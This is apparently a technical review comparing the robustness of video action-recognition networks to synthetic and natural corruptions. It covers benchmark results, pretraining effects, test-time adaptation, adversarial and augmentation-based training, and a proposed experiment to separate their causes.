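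$$\gamma^a_{c,s}=1-\frac{A_0-A_{c,s}}{100},\qquad \gamma^r_{c,s}=1-\frac{A_0-A_{c,s}}{A_0}=\frac{A_{c,s}}{A_0}$$

Averaged over the same corruptions, $\gamma^r$ is therefore identical to rPC. Both give the share of clean accuracy that survives the damage.

The absolute and relative measures can rank networks differently. Suppose noise lowers one network's accuracy from 80% to 60% and another's from 50% to 35%. The second network has higher absolute robustness (0.85 versus 0.80) because it lost fewer percentage points, but the first has higher relative robustness (0.75 versus 0.70) because it kept a larger share of its original accuracy. The first network is also more accurate on the noisy videos, which is what matters when choosing between them.

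Absolute robustness is especially misleading for weak networks, which have few points to lose. A 3D ResNet trained from scratch on HMDB-51 has an absolute robustness of 0.84 under Gaussian noise but a relative robustness of 0.38. Rearranging the two formulas gives the clean accuracy:

$$A_0=100\,\frac{1-\gamma^a}{1-\gamma^r}$$

For this network it is about 26%, and noise reduces it to about 10%. The comparisons below therefore use relative robustness, as a percentage.

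Image researchers often use a third measure, described by Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*. The mean corruption error divides a network's errors on each corruption by those of a fixed baseline network, then averages the ratios:

$$\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_c\frac{\sum_s E_{c,s}}{\sum_s E^{\text{base}}_{c,s}}$$

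Here E is the error rate. The division stops a few very difficult corruptions from dominating the average. Neither video benchmark makes this correction, so their averages depend more on which corruptions the designers included.

### Twelve corruptions on two kinds of video

Yi and colleagues chose 200 classes from Kinetics and 87 from Something-Something v2, where the order of frames matters more. They call the clean subsets Mini Kinetics and Mini SSV2. Every network received 32 frames of 224 × 224 pixels. Six networks are 3D CNNs, TAM is a 2D CNN that combines features from different frames, and TimeSformer is the only Transformer.

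| Network | Mini Kinetics: clean | mPC | rPC | Mini SSV2: clean | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3D | 69.4% | 56.9% | 82.0% | 58.2% | 45.3% | 77.7% |
| I3D | 70.5% | 57.7% | 81.8% | 58.5% | 46.1% | 78.9% |
| 3D ResNet-18 | 66.2% | 53.3% | 80.5% | 53.0% | 40.8% | 76.9% |
| 3D ResNet-50 | 73.0% | 59.2% | 81.1% | 57.4% | 44.1% | 76.8% |
| SlowFast | 69.2% | 54.3% | 78.5% | 48.7% | 36.2% | 74.3% |
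| X3D-M | 62.6% | 48.6% | 77.6% | 49.9% | 39.3% | 78.7% |
| TAM | 66.9% | 50.8% | 75.9% | 61.8% | 45.7% | 73.9% |
| TimeSformer | 82.2% | 71.4% | 86.9% | 60.5% | 49.7% | 82.2% |

The Mini SSV2 averages in the table are recalculated from the twelve separate results for each network. For the six 3D CNNs, the averages printed in the paper are 1.4 to 2.5 points higher than the recalculated ones. The printed rPC of S3D, 81.8%, is almost level with TimeSformer's, but the recalculated values put TimeSformer 3.3 points ahead of the best CNN.

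On Mini Kinetics, TimeSformer has the highest accuracy under all twelve corruptions and keeps the largest share of its clean accuracy under ten of them. The exceptions are fog, where S3D keeps 69% and TimeSformer 67%, and lower frame rates, where SlowFast keeps 99.0% and TimeSformer 98.7%. The widest gap is under shot noise, where TimeSformer keeps 91%, I3D 80% and SlowFast 48%.

TimeSformer's lead is much narrower in scope on Mini SSV2. It has the highest accuracy on only five of the twelve corruptions, and nearly all of its advantage comes from three of them. Under rain it reaches 52.2%, while the best CNN reaches 37.0% and 3D ResNet-50 reaches 24.4%. It leads by 9 points under motion blur and by 7 points at lower frame rates. Over the other nine corruptions, TAM averages 49.5% and TimeSformer 49.1%, and I3D and S3D keep a larger share of their clean accuracy than TimeSformer.

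Damage to the frame sequence also does more harm when the action depends on frame order. At a lower frame rate, every network loses less than 2 points on Mini Kinetics, but on Mini SSV2 the CNNs lose 9.5 to 11.9 points and TimeSformer loses 3.4. Packet loss does surprisingly little harm on Mini Kinetics, even when a person couldn't recognise some of the frames, because the remaining frames usually show enough of the scene.

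Yi and colleagues conclude that robustness grows with clean accuracy, computation and model size. Clean accuracy is clearly linked to mPC, which is almost inevitable because a more accurate network starts from a higher level. On Mini Kinetics, the seven CNNs rank in nearly the same order by clean accuracy and by mPC. The link between clean accuracy and rPC is weaker. 3D ResNet-50's clean accuracy is 10.4 points higher than X3D-M's, but its rPC is only 3.5 points higher (13.5 in the paper's text).

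The main evidence linking computation to robustness comes from three networks with related designs. 3D ResNet-50 needs 180.2 billion operations per clip, SlowFast 46.5 billion and X3D-M 17.5 billion, and their rPC on Mini Kinetics falls in the same order. Shot noise accounts for much of the difference. Without it, SlowFast trails 3D ResNet-50 by 1.0 point instead of 2.6, and X3D-M trails 3D ResNet-50 by 2.3 points instead of 3.5. On Mini SSV2, however, X3D-M has the highest rPC of the three, and enlarging the 3D ResNet from 18 to 50 layers leaves the recalculated rPC unchanged. A trade-off between efficiency and robustness is therefore plausible for noise, but these results don't establish it as a general rule.

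### Ninety perturbations on four datasets

Schiappa and colleagues tested 18 kinds of damage at five severities on Kinetics-400, Something-Something v2, UCF-101 and HMDB-51. They included two Transformers, TimeSformer and MViT, which lowers its resolution in stages as a CNN does. R3D is a 3D ResNet. The relative robustness on Kinetics-400 was:

| Network | Weights (millions) | Operations (billions) | Blur | Noise | Compression | Camera | Temporal | Mean |
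|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3D | 32.5 | 55.1 | 70% | 61% | 88% | 85% | 97% | 80% |
| I3D | 28.0 | 75.1 | 72% | 61% | 87% | 85% | 96% | 80% |
| SlowFast | 34.6 | 66.6 | 73% | 53% | 89% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| X3D | 3.8 | 5.15 | 75% | 62% | 86% | 84% | 94% | 80% |
| MViT | 36.6 | 70.7 | 82% | 91% | 93% | 92% | 95% | 91% |
| TimeSformer | 122 | 196 | 79% | 84% | 92% | 93% | 96% | 88% |

The Transformers are more robust overall, and noise accounts for about half of the difference. Under Gaussian and impulse noise, the CNNs keep between 34% and 49% of their accuracy, TimeSformer about 75% and MViT 87%. Without the noise column, the Transformers average about 90% and the CNNs 84% to 85%. However, X3D is the most robust to defocus blur, at 85%, and R3D is a point or two ahead of the Transformers on temporal damage, where every network does well.

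Network size explains little of the difference in robustness here. X3D has about a ninth of R3D's weights and a tenth of its operations but the same mean, and MViT is ahead of TimeSformer with less than a third of the weights. Wang and colleagues similarly found in a survey of image models that larger networks and larger training sets don't reliably improve robustness to corruption. The comparison with Yi and colleagues is loose, because each benchmark has only a few networks and they differ in much more than size.

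Something-Something v2 again gives a different picture:

| Damage | I3D | SlowFast | X3D | TimeSformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 42% | 12% | 57% | 46% |
| Shot noise | 53% | 38% | 81% | 75% |
| Defocus blur | 81% | 78% | 80% | 69% |
| Motion blur | 66% | 58% | 77% | 73% |
| JPEG | 58% | 44% | 76% | 74% |
| MPEG-2 | 41% | 39% | 73% | 67% |
| Fixed tilt | 74% | 76% | 72% | 71% |
| Rotation varying by frame | 30% | 10% | 39% | 73% |
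| Skipped frames | 60% | 64% | 88% | 98% |
| Reversal | 23% | 22% | 26% | 46% |
| Shuffling within segments | 56% | 58% | 88% | 98% |
| Shuffling of segments | 77% | 48% | 40% | 74% |
| Frozen frames | 43% | 49% | 65% | 76% |

X3D, by far the smallest network, keeps a larger share of its accuracy than TimeSformer under all ten kinds of noise, blur and compression. This is not apparent from the paper's blur average for X3D, which is printed as 67% although the three results average 84%. TimeSformer does better under most temporal corruptions, and its lead is largest when the picture rotates by a different angle in each frame. With the blur figure corrected, both networks keep an average of 72% of their accuracy across the five groups of corruptions.

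The effect of rotation depends on the dataset. On Kinetics-400, all the networks are more robust to random rotation than to a fixed tilt. R3D, for example, keeps 92% of its accuracy under random rotation and 67% under a fixed tilt. Schiappa and colleagues suggest that random angles leave a few frames nearly upright, which is enough when one good frame can identify the action. On Something-Something v2, random rotation harms the CNNs far more than a fixed tilt does, probably because it moves the whole picture much more than the hand moves.

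Unlike low accuracy on the other corruptions, low accuracy on reversed videos may mean that a network distinguishes direction well. If someone pushes a cup from left to right, the reversed video shows it moving from right to left, which is another class in this dataset. The benchmark keeps the original label, so a prediction that matches the reversed motion counts as an error.

TimeSformer's 98% under shuffling within segments may also overstate its tolerance of disordered frames. The network receives only eight widely spaced frames, so small shuffles may hardly change its input. It loses more than half its accuracy under reversal, so it should lose more than 2% if a 64-frame shuffle really scrambled that input.

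### What the comparison isolates

In both benchmarks, the models differ in more than architecture. In the tests by Yi and colleagues, TimeSformer also has much higher clean accuracy than the CNNs on Mini Kinetics. Dividing by clean accuracy, as rPC does, may not fully correct for this, because a network that classifies a clean clip by a wide margin can tolerate more corruption before its prediction changes. Clean accuracy is closer on Mini SSV2, at 58.5% for I3D and 60.5% for TimeSformer, and the gap in rPC is 3.3 points, compared with 5.1 on Mini Kinetics.

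All models in that benchmark have the same input length, but those in the benchmark by Schiappa and colleagues do not. R3D, I3D and TimeSformer take 8 frames, X3D and MViT take 16, and SlowFast takes 32. The frames are also spaced differently, so a TimeSformer clip covers about 256 frames of the original video and an R3D clip covers 64. These differences should matter most when frames are skipped, frozen or reordered.

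Pretraining is the most serious difference. Published TimeSformer models start from an image Transformer trained on ImageNet, and Yi and colleagues' account of their training doesn't mention how any network was initialised. Schiappa and colleagues, however, trained five networks on UCF-101 both from scratch and after pretraining on Kinetics-400. The table gives relative robustness, and the last column is the plain average of the five groups:

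| Network | Start | Blur | Noise | Compression | Camera | Temporal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3D | Scratch | 51% | 40% | 86% | 74% | 92% | 69% |
| R3D | Pretrained | 55% | 55% | 65% | 76% | 95% | 69% |
| I3D | Scratch | 59% | 51% | 89% | 71% | 92% | 72% |
| I3D | Pretrained | 57% | 62% | 63% | 71% | 96% | 70% |
| SlowFast | Scratch | 62% | 45% | 86% | 51% | 81% | 65% |
| SlowFast | Pretrained | 59% | 52% | 70% | 62% | 87% | 66% |
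| X3D | Scratch | 76% | 44% | 93% | 63% | 90% | 73% |
| X3D | Pretrained | 62% | 31% | 86% | 72% | 91% | 68% |
| MViT | Scratch | 67% | 78% | 94% | 55% | 73% | 73% |
| MViT | Pretrained | 79% | 87% | 83% | 89% | 93% | 86% |
| TimeSformer | Pretrained | 83% | 75% | 91% | 95% | 98% | 88% |

Without pretraining, MViT is no more robust on average than X3D or I3D. It is much more robust to noise, but less robust than R3D to camera motion and temporal damage. Pretraining raises MViT's robustness by 13 points, while the CNNs' robustness stays roughly the same or falls slightly. The pattern on HMDB-51 is similar but weaker. MViT and I3D both score 72% without pretraining, and pretraining adds 7 points for MViT and one to four points for R3D, I3D and SlowFast.

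Pretraining still helps CNNs. It raises R3D's clean accuracy on UCF-101 from about 59% to 83%, so a constant relative robustness means more correct answers on damaged video. The drop under compression is odd and affects all four CNNs as well as MViT. The networks may learn from Kinetics to use fine detail that compression removes.

Most of the Transformers' advantage on small datasets therefore depends on pretraining, while their advantage under noise appears even without it. The Kinetics-400 results give some support for an effect of architecture, since MViT was trained on Kinetics without image pretraining. But its training also used strong augmentation, such as blending clips and erasing parts of them, which the older CNN recipes lack. To separate the causes, a study would need to train a CNN and a Transformer on the same data, with the same augmentation and frames, and stop both at about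 the same clean accuracy.

### Natural changes in the footage

Synthetic corruptions leave the actor, the room and the camera position unchanged. To test larger changes, Schiappa and colleagues built UCF101-DS from YouTube videos. They searched for UCF-101 class names combined with terms such as "at night", "vintage" or "underwater", checked the results by hand, and cut them into clips shorter than ten seconds. The dataset has 4,708 clips in 47 classes, with 63 kinds of change sorted into 15 groups.

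When both were trained on ordinary UCF-101, MViT was usually more robust than a 3D ResNet-50, particularly to occlusion, new scenery and differences in the actors' ethnicity. The ResNet did better with changes of playback speed and with very young or old actors, but neither model was reliable on footage with any of these differences.

The age, ethnicity and occlusion groups have only 47, 50 and 59 clips, too few for firm conclusions. The full set of clips comes from only 536 videos, and one long haircut video supplied 76 of them. MViT classified 32 of those 76 correctly, and the ResNet 18. Clips from the same video share most of their content, so they provide less evidence than the same number of clips from separate videos.

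Kim's doctoral thesis, *Towards efficient and robust action recognition*, proposes another way to measure robustness to natural shifts. Normally, a network trained on UCF-101 can be tested on Kinetics only on the classes the two datasets share. Kim instead averages the network's features over each class's training videos in the new dataset to get a prototype for that class, then assigns each test video to the prototype with the highest cosine similarity. The weights stay fixed and the class lists need not match. The result reflects how well the features separate the new classes, but does not test the network's original final layer.

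### Tests of newer models

The newest architectures in either benchmark date from 2021. The closest recent work, *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026), compares four large pretrained Transformers of similar size. VideoMAEv2 learned by reconstructing hidden pixels, and VideoPrism by matching videos to text and then predicting hidden content. V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 learned to predict the features of hidden regions instead of their pixels. Alrasheed and colleagues froze all four and trained the same small classifier on top of each.

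One study applied six image corruptions, including motion blur, snow and impulse noise, at three severities to 500 videos from Something-Something v2. V-JEPA 2.1 had the highest accuracy at every severity and kept the largest share of its accuracy under five of the six corruptions. V-JEPA 2 came next, and accuracy fell faster for VideoMAEv2 and VideoPrism. The ranking was the same on 1,653 clips from a dataset of first-person videos of kitchen activities.

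Alrasheed and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the features of a clean video and those of its damaged copy. VideoPrism had the most stable features but lost the largest share of its accuracy. When they blanked out many small blocks of the video, VideoPrism's similarity stayed above 0.98 while its accuracy dropped to 2.7%. V-JEPA 2.1 classified 46.1% of the same clips correctly.

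Corruption can change a video's predicted label while barely changing the direction of its feature vector. For example, the feature vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but a classifier that uses the sign of the second number gives them different labels. If all videos share a large common component, corruption can have this effect by erasing the small part that separates the classes.

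All four models are Transformers, so something else must explain the differences between them. Alrasheed and colleagues favour the training objective as the explanation. They doubt that the amount of data is the cause, because the first V-JEPA performs much like V-JEPA 2 despite being trained on about a tenth as much. The models also differ in resolution, clip length and the content of their training data, so they don't claim to have isolated the objective's effect. They also report that a TimeSformer trained on the task matched the others fairly well on clean video but not under corruption or occlusion, so being a Transformer is evidently not enough to make a model robust.

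Results from action detection point the same way. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Temporal Action Detection Models Against Temporal Corruptions*, damaged only the middle 1%, 5% or 10% of the frames in each action, with black frames, blur, overexposure, occlusion or packet loss. They ran two detectors on features from I3D and from VideoMAEv2. These are the mean average precisions on the THUMOS14 dataset:

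| Detector | Features | Clean | Damaged | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer | I3D | 61.5 | 50.6 | 82.3% |
| ActionFormer | VideoMAEv2 | 73.8 | 58.3 | 79.0% |
| TriDet | I3D | 61.3 | 51.7 | 84.3% |
| TriDet | VideoMAEv2 | 75.2 | 61.1 | 81.3% |

The newer Transformer detects actions better on corrupted video, but its relative drop from its clean score is about three percentage points larger. Zeng and colleagues attribute most of the drop to errors in locating the action rather than classifying it, so these figures are weak evidence about classification.

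Video-language models have been tested in other ways. In *TemRobBench*, a 2025 benchmark summarised in *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026), large multimodal models often disregard motion when given videos with inconsistencies over time. Plinskiy and colleagues include VideoMAEv2 and InternVideo2 in their benchmark but test attacks, not corruptions. No published test appears to compare VideoMAE, InternVideo or a video-language model with CNNs on the same classification task under either set of corruptions described above. It is therefore unknown whether the ranking from 2021 and 2023 still holds.

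### Adapting to damaged video during use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network to the videos it receives, without using their labels. *Video Test-Time Adaptation for Action Recognition* (2022) introduces ViTTA, which compares the statistics of the network's features on incoming videos with those stored from training. If a feature averaged 0 on clean clips and now averages 2 because of fog, ViTTA updates the weights to bring the average back towards 0. It keeps a running estimate of the new statistics because the videos arrive one after another. It also trains the network to give consistent predictions for different frames sampled from the same video.

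The 2022 paper tests ViTTA with 12 corruptions on three action datasets and reports that it compares well with earlier adaptation methods, both when every video has the same corruption and when the corruption changes at random from video to video. The random case is harder because the running estimate mixes several corruptions, and a correction for fog may not suit noise.

Repeated adaptation can also reduce accuracy. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025) tests adaptation on audio-visual models, with both the sound and the images corrupted. One of them, CAV-MAE, has 88.10% accuracy on clean clips from Kinetics-Sounds. Its accuracy fell far below that when it adapted to one corruption after another at the highest severity without being reset. Each update starts from weights that the previous corruption has already shifted, so errors can accumulate. A system that adapts continuously would need a way to detect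 this build-up and return to its original weights.

These results don't show whether adaptation changes the ranking of CNNs and Transformers. The audio-visual models are tested with both signals corrupted and can rely on one when the other is worse, so their accuracy isn't comparable with that of a network that uses only the frames. Adaptation also adds computation during use, because updating the weights requires a backward pass.

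## What adversarial training does to corruption robustness

PGD-AT with a budget of 8/255 trains a model on changes of at most eight levels per colour value, but a corruption can change values much more. If fog reduces contrast by 60%, a pixel that was 50 levels brighter than the average is then only 20 levels brighter, a change of 30 levels. A model with good robust accuracy may therefore still have poor accuracy in fog.

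Adversarial training may still help somewhat against noise. Random noise does far less harm than an attack of the same size, because its effects on the loss mostly cancel out. A network that withstands small attacks should therefore tolerate much larger random noise. Fog and contrast changes shift whole regions of the picture together, so their effects may not cancel.

### The frequency account

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference by spatial frequency. The Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, from low frequencies (broad shapes) to high frequencies (fine detail). Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so relative to the image it is strongest in fine detail. Blur also affects mainly fine detail, whereas fog and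 contrast changes affect mainly broad shapes.

In ordinary training, a network can learn to use any feature that predicts the label, including detail that people hardly see. An ImageNet network that received only high-frequency content still reached 50% accuracy. Adversarial training makes such detail unreliable, so the network depends more on coarse content and should lose more accuracy when a corruption damages that content.

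To test this on CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed total size, restricted to certain frequencies. When the noise used only the lowest frequencies (a 3 × 3 block of the 32 × 32 Fourier spectrum), the normally trained network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. With high-frequency noise, the adversarially trained network did much better.

They also tested 15 common corruptions, averaging accuracy over five severities. The table shows some of the results. The low-pass network has a filter in front that removes fine detail, and AutoAugment trains on a varied mixture of image transformations:

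| Test images | Ordinary | Adversarial | Gaussian noise | Low-pass | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 80.5% | 77.2% | 86.1% | 84.9% |
| JPEG | 80.1% | 85.4% | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.4% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 92.4% | 90.0% | 96.4% |
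| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 83.0% | 86.1% |

Whether adversarial training improves corruption robustness overall depends on the measure. It raises average accuracy by 3.7 points, with gains on eight corruptions and losses on seven. But the mean corruption error, which measures errors relative to those of the ordinary network, worsens from 100 to 108. This is partly because the adversarially trained network makes about 2.6 times as many errors as the ordinary one under brightness changes, even though these changes lower its accuracy by only 0.2 points from its clean level.

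Adversarial training looks much better when accuracy under corruption is measured as a share of clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network keeps 93% on average and the ordinary one keeps 80%. Fog is the only one of the 15 corruptions where the adversarially trained network keeps a smaller share (83% compared with 93%). Most of its apparent weakness under brightness and contrast changes therefore comes from its lower clean accuracy. Severe contrast changes may be an exception, because Yin and colleagues cite earlier work by Nicolas Ford and colleagues in which adversarial training lowered accuracy at the highest contrast severity from 85.66% to 55.29%.

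Frequency doesn't fully explain corruption robustness, either. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, and its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not coarse content, because it makes up most of the picture.

An attacker can perturb low frequencies as well as high ones, so removing fine detail doesn't make a network robust to attacks. PGD perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies.

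### Later work on images

*Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also reports that training on noise or attacks helps against high-frequency corruptions, and describes robustness to fog, haze and contrast changes as harder to achieve. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021) finds no consensus in earlier work, but reports that adversarial training gives good results on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet when the attack budget is well chosen. A budget chosen to resist attacks may therefore be wrong for corruptions.

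According to the same paper, adversarial training can outperform training on simple Gaussian noise because a network trained on noise of one strength can overfit to that strength and do badly on other corruptions. Combining adversarial training with augmentation methods such as AugMix brought further gains.

The corruptions themselves can also be adversarial. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) trains on images altered by a second network, whose settings an optimiser adjusts to make the images hard to classify. Random settings did not produce the most robust classifiers. This supports training on hard examples, but these examples differ greatly from the faint perturbations used in PGD-AT.

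### Direct evidence from video

The most direct evidence on video comes from two tests in Wang and colleagues' work on VFAT-WS, the single-step method with augmentation and consistency losses. One repeats the filtered-noise experiment to compare ordinary training, PGD-AT, TF-AUG (which combines the coarse content of one frame with the fine detail of another) and VFAT-W (TF-AUG with a one-step attack). Models trained with any of the last three methods tolerated high-frequency noise better than models trained the ordinary way.

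TF-AUG tolerated fine-grained noise best, although it involves no attack and by itself gives very little protection against AutoAttack. A video network can therefore learn to tolerate such noise while remaining almost defenceless against attacks.

Models trained with TF-AUG or VFAT-W lost accuracy faster than ordinarily trained models when the noise was restricted to the lowest frequencies, but were more robust once it included higher frequencies too. This resembles the results on images, but Wang and colleagues describe the faster loss at low frequencies only for the two methods that use TF-AUG. The augmentation could have caused it, so the test doesn't establish that PGD-AT alone makes video networks more sensitive to coarse changes.

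The other test measures the accuracy of a 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 on UCF-101 under each type of corruption. Wang and colleagues report that VFAT-WS was more robust than both one-step PGD training and OUD, the method with a restoration network. They don't say in the text how much more robust it was or how severe the corruptions were.

The comparison doesn't include an ordinarily trained network, so it can't show whether adversarial training improves corruption robustness. Clean accuracy on this network was 50.44% after ordinary training, 44.18% with VFAT-WS and 41.43% with OUD. If ordinary training kept 80% of its clean accuracy on corrupted videos and the other two kept 93%, as on CIFAR-10, accuracy on those videos would be 40.4% for ordinary training, 41.1% for VFAT-WS and 38.5% for OUD. VFAT-WS would beat OUD by 2.6 points but ordinary training by only 0.7, and a small change in the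 assumed percentages would be enough to put ordinary training ahead of VFAT-WS.

VFAT-WS's lead could also come from its augmentation. *Exploring Temporally Dynamic Data Augmentation for Video Recognition* (2022) tested several augmentations on Kinetics videos compressed with H.264. Automatically chosen image transformations improved robustness to compression without any attack, and DynaAugment, which varies the transformations over time, did best at every severity. Mixing two videos, as MixUp and CutMix do, gave less robustness. VFAT-WS combines those two methods, so if augmentation explains its lead, TF-AUG may matter more than the mixing.

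Wang and colleagues took their corruptions from a benchmark designed for still images, which does not include lost packets, frozen frames or a reduced frame rate. It is also unclear what the frequency account predicts for these, since a frozen frame, for example, can be sharp. The paper's Video Swin results cover only attacks, so they provide no evidence about how robust Transformers are to corruption.

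### Adversarial examples used as augmentation

Two other video methods train on adversarial examples to improve accuracy on unaltered or unfamiliar footage, not to resist attacks. *Improve Video Representation with Temporal Adversarial Augmentation* (Duan, Fan and colleagues, 2023) presents TAF, which uses PGD to shift a network's attention towards frames it had mostly ignored. Attacked clips pass through separate batch normalisation layers, and the finished network uses only the layers for clean clips. The loss weights clean clips at 0.7 and attacked clips at 0.3.

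TAF raised clean accuracy by 0.4 to 1.3 points in tests of several CNNs on three datasets where the order of frames matters. In one of these tests, TAF gained 1.3 points, compared with 0.5 for fine-tuning with ordinary adversarial perturbations. Duan and colleagues also report better accuracy on corrupted videos, though some of that improvement may reflect the higher clean accuracy. The improvement is also weak evidence about PGD-AT, which trains only on attacked clips and usually lowers clean accuracy.

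Kim and colleagues' method optimises the settings of image transformations, and is the only one of these methods tested on Transformers as well as a CNN. It makes the transformations harder as training proceeds and adds a loss term that discourages overconfident predictions on the altered videos. On footage from a different dataset, TSM, Video Swin and UniFormer all performed better with this method than with random augmentation or no augmentation. Kim and colleagues did not test on synthetic corruptions, because a test is less informative when training includes the same kinds of change.

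### Training on damaged video

A simpler option is to train on corrupted videos directly, which needs no attack steps. Schiappa and colleagues did this on UCF-101 with networks pretrained on Kinetics-400. They trained one version on Gaussian noise, speckle noise and rotation, another on shuffled, frozen and skipped frames, and a third on both groups. A fourth used PixMix, which blends each frame with fractal patterns. Apart from PixMix, training used severities 1 to 3 and testing used 4 and 5. The spatial test also included corruptions absent from training, such as shot and impulse noise.

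Training on noise and rotation or on PixMix made a ResNet-50 more robust, but training on the full mixture made it less robust. The Transformer MViT benefited less. Schiappa and colleagues also tested the networks on UCF101-DS, their collection of unusual YouTube footage. Their published score is 2 minus the ratio of the clean-trained network's accuracy to that of the network trained on damaged video. Converting it gives the approximate accuracy of each network as a percentage of the clean-trained version's:

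| Network | Noise and rotation | Frame damage | Both | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 119% | 114% | 106% | 112% |
| X3D | 133% | 91% | 114% | 98% |
| R(2+1)D | 88% | 119% | 102% | 61% |
| MViT | 52% | 56% | 71% | 58% |

The three CNNs gain accuracy in eight of twelve cases, while MViT, the only Transformer, loses accuracy in all four. Schiappa and colleagues conclude that training on damaged video helps CNNs more than Transformers. The table is consistent with that, but one Transformer is weak evidence, and a CNN, R(2+1)D, can lose accuracy too. MViT's losses are also so large that unsuitable training settings are a plausible cause.

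Image Transformers don't show the same losses. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (June 2026) fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Despite the title, the fine-tuning involved no attack. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3% and hardly changed accuracy on clean pictures.

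Training on blur brought little or no improvement on noisy pictures, and training on noise brought little or none on blurred ones. Gao and colleagues expected the two to differ because they class blur as a low-frequency corruption. Yin and colleagues group blur with noise because both affect fine detail, and their noise-trained CNN did improve on several kinds of blur. The frequency account may therefore apply less well to Transformers. However, Gao and colleagues tested on only 1,000 pictures, so they could have missed a small gain, and they used only one corruption of each kind.

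More varied training can transfer better to unseen corruptions. Yin and colleagues also trained CNNs on all the corruptions they could generate except one, then tested on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 90.2% on impulse noise and from 82.3% to 90.2% under contrast changes. The training set still contained other kinds of noise, which probably explains much of the gain on impulse noise. Nobody appears to have run this test on video.

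### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would train a 3D CNN and a video Transformer from the same pretraining data, with the same augmentation and number of frames. Each network would need at least these training runs, repeated with several random seeds:

| Training | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Baseline for clean and corrupted video |
| Ordinary with TF-AUG and mixing | Effect of augmentation alone |
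| PGD-AT at several budgets | Effect of the attack and its strength |
| PGD-AT with the same augmentation | Whether the attack adds anything to augmentation |
| Gaussian noise | Whether random noise works as well as an attack |
| Damaged video, with some types left out | Transfer to unfamiliar damage |

The tests should cover fog, contrast changes, noise, blur, video compression and packet loss, with results for each corruption as well as an average. Reporting accuracy on corrupted videos, accuracy on clean videos and the share of clean accuracy kept under corruption would show whether a gain is large enough to offset the loss in clean accuracy. The same networks should be tested with AutoAttack to check that the adversarial training worked. A second dataset, such as Something-Something v2, would show whether the results hold when the order of frames matters.

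Testing a network's corruption robustness takes little computation compared with adversarially training it. The UCF-101 benchmark by Schiappa and colleagues contains 340,380 corrupted videos, so testing one clip from each requires about 340,000 forward passes. One epoch of ten-step PGD-AT on the 9,537 training videos takes as much computation as about 315,000 forward passes. A group that has trained a network this way for 40 epochs could therefore run the corruption benchmark with less than 3% more computation.
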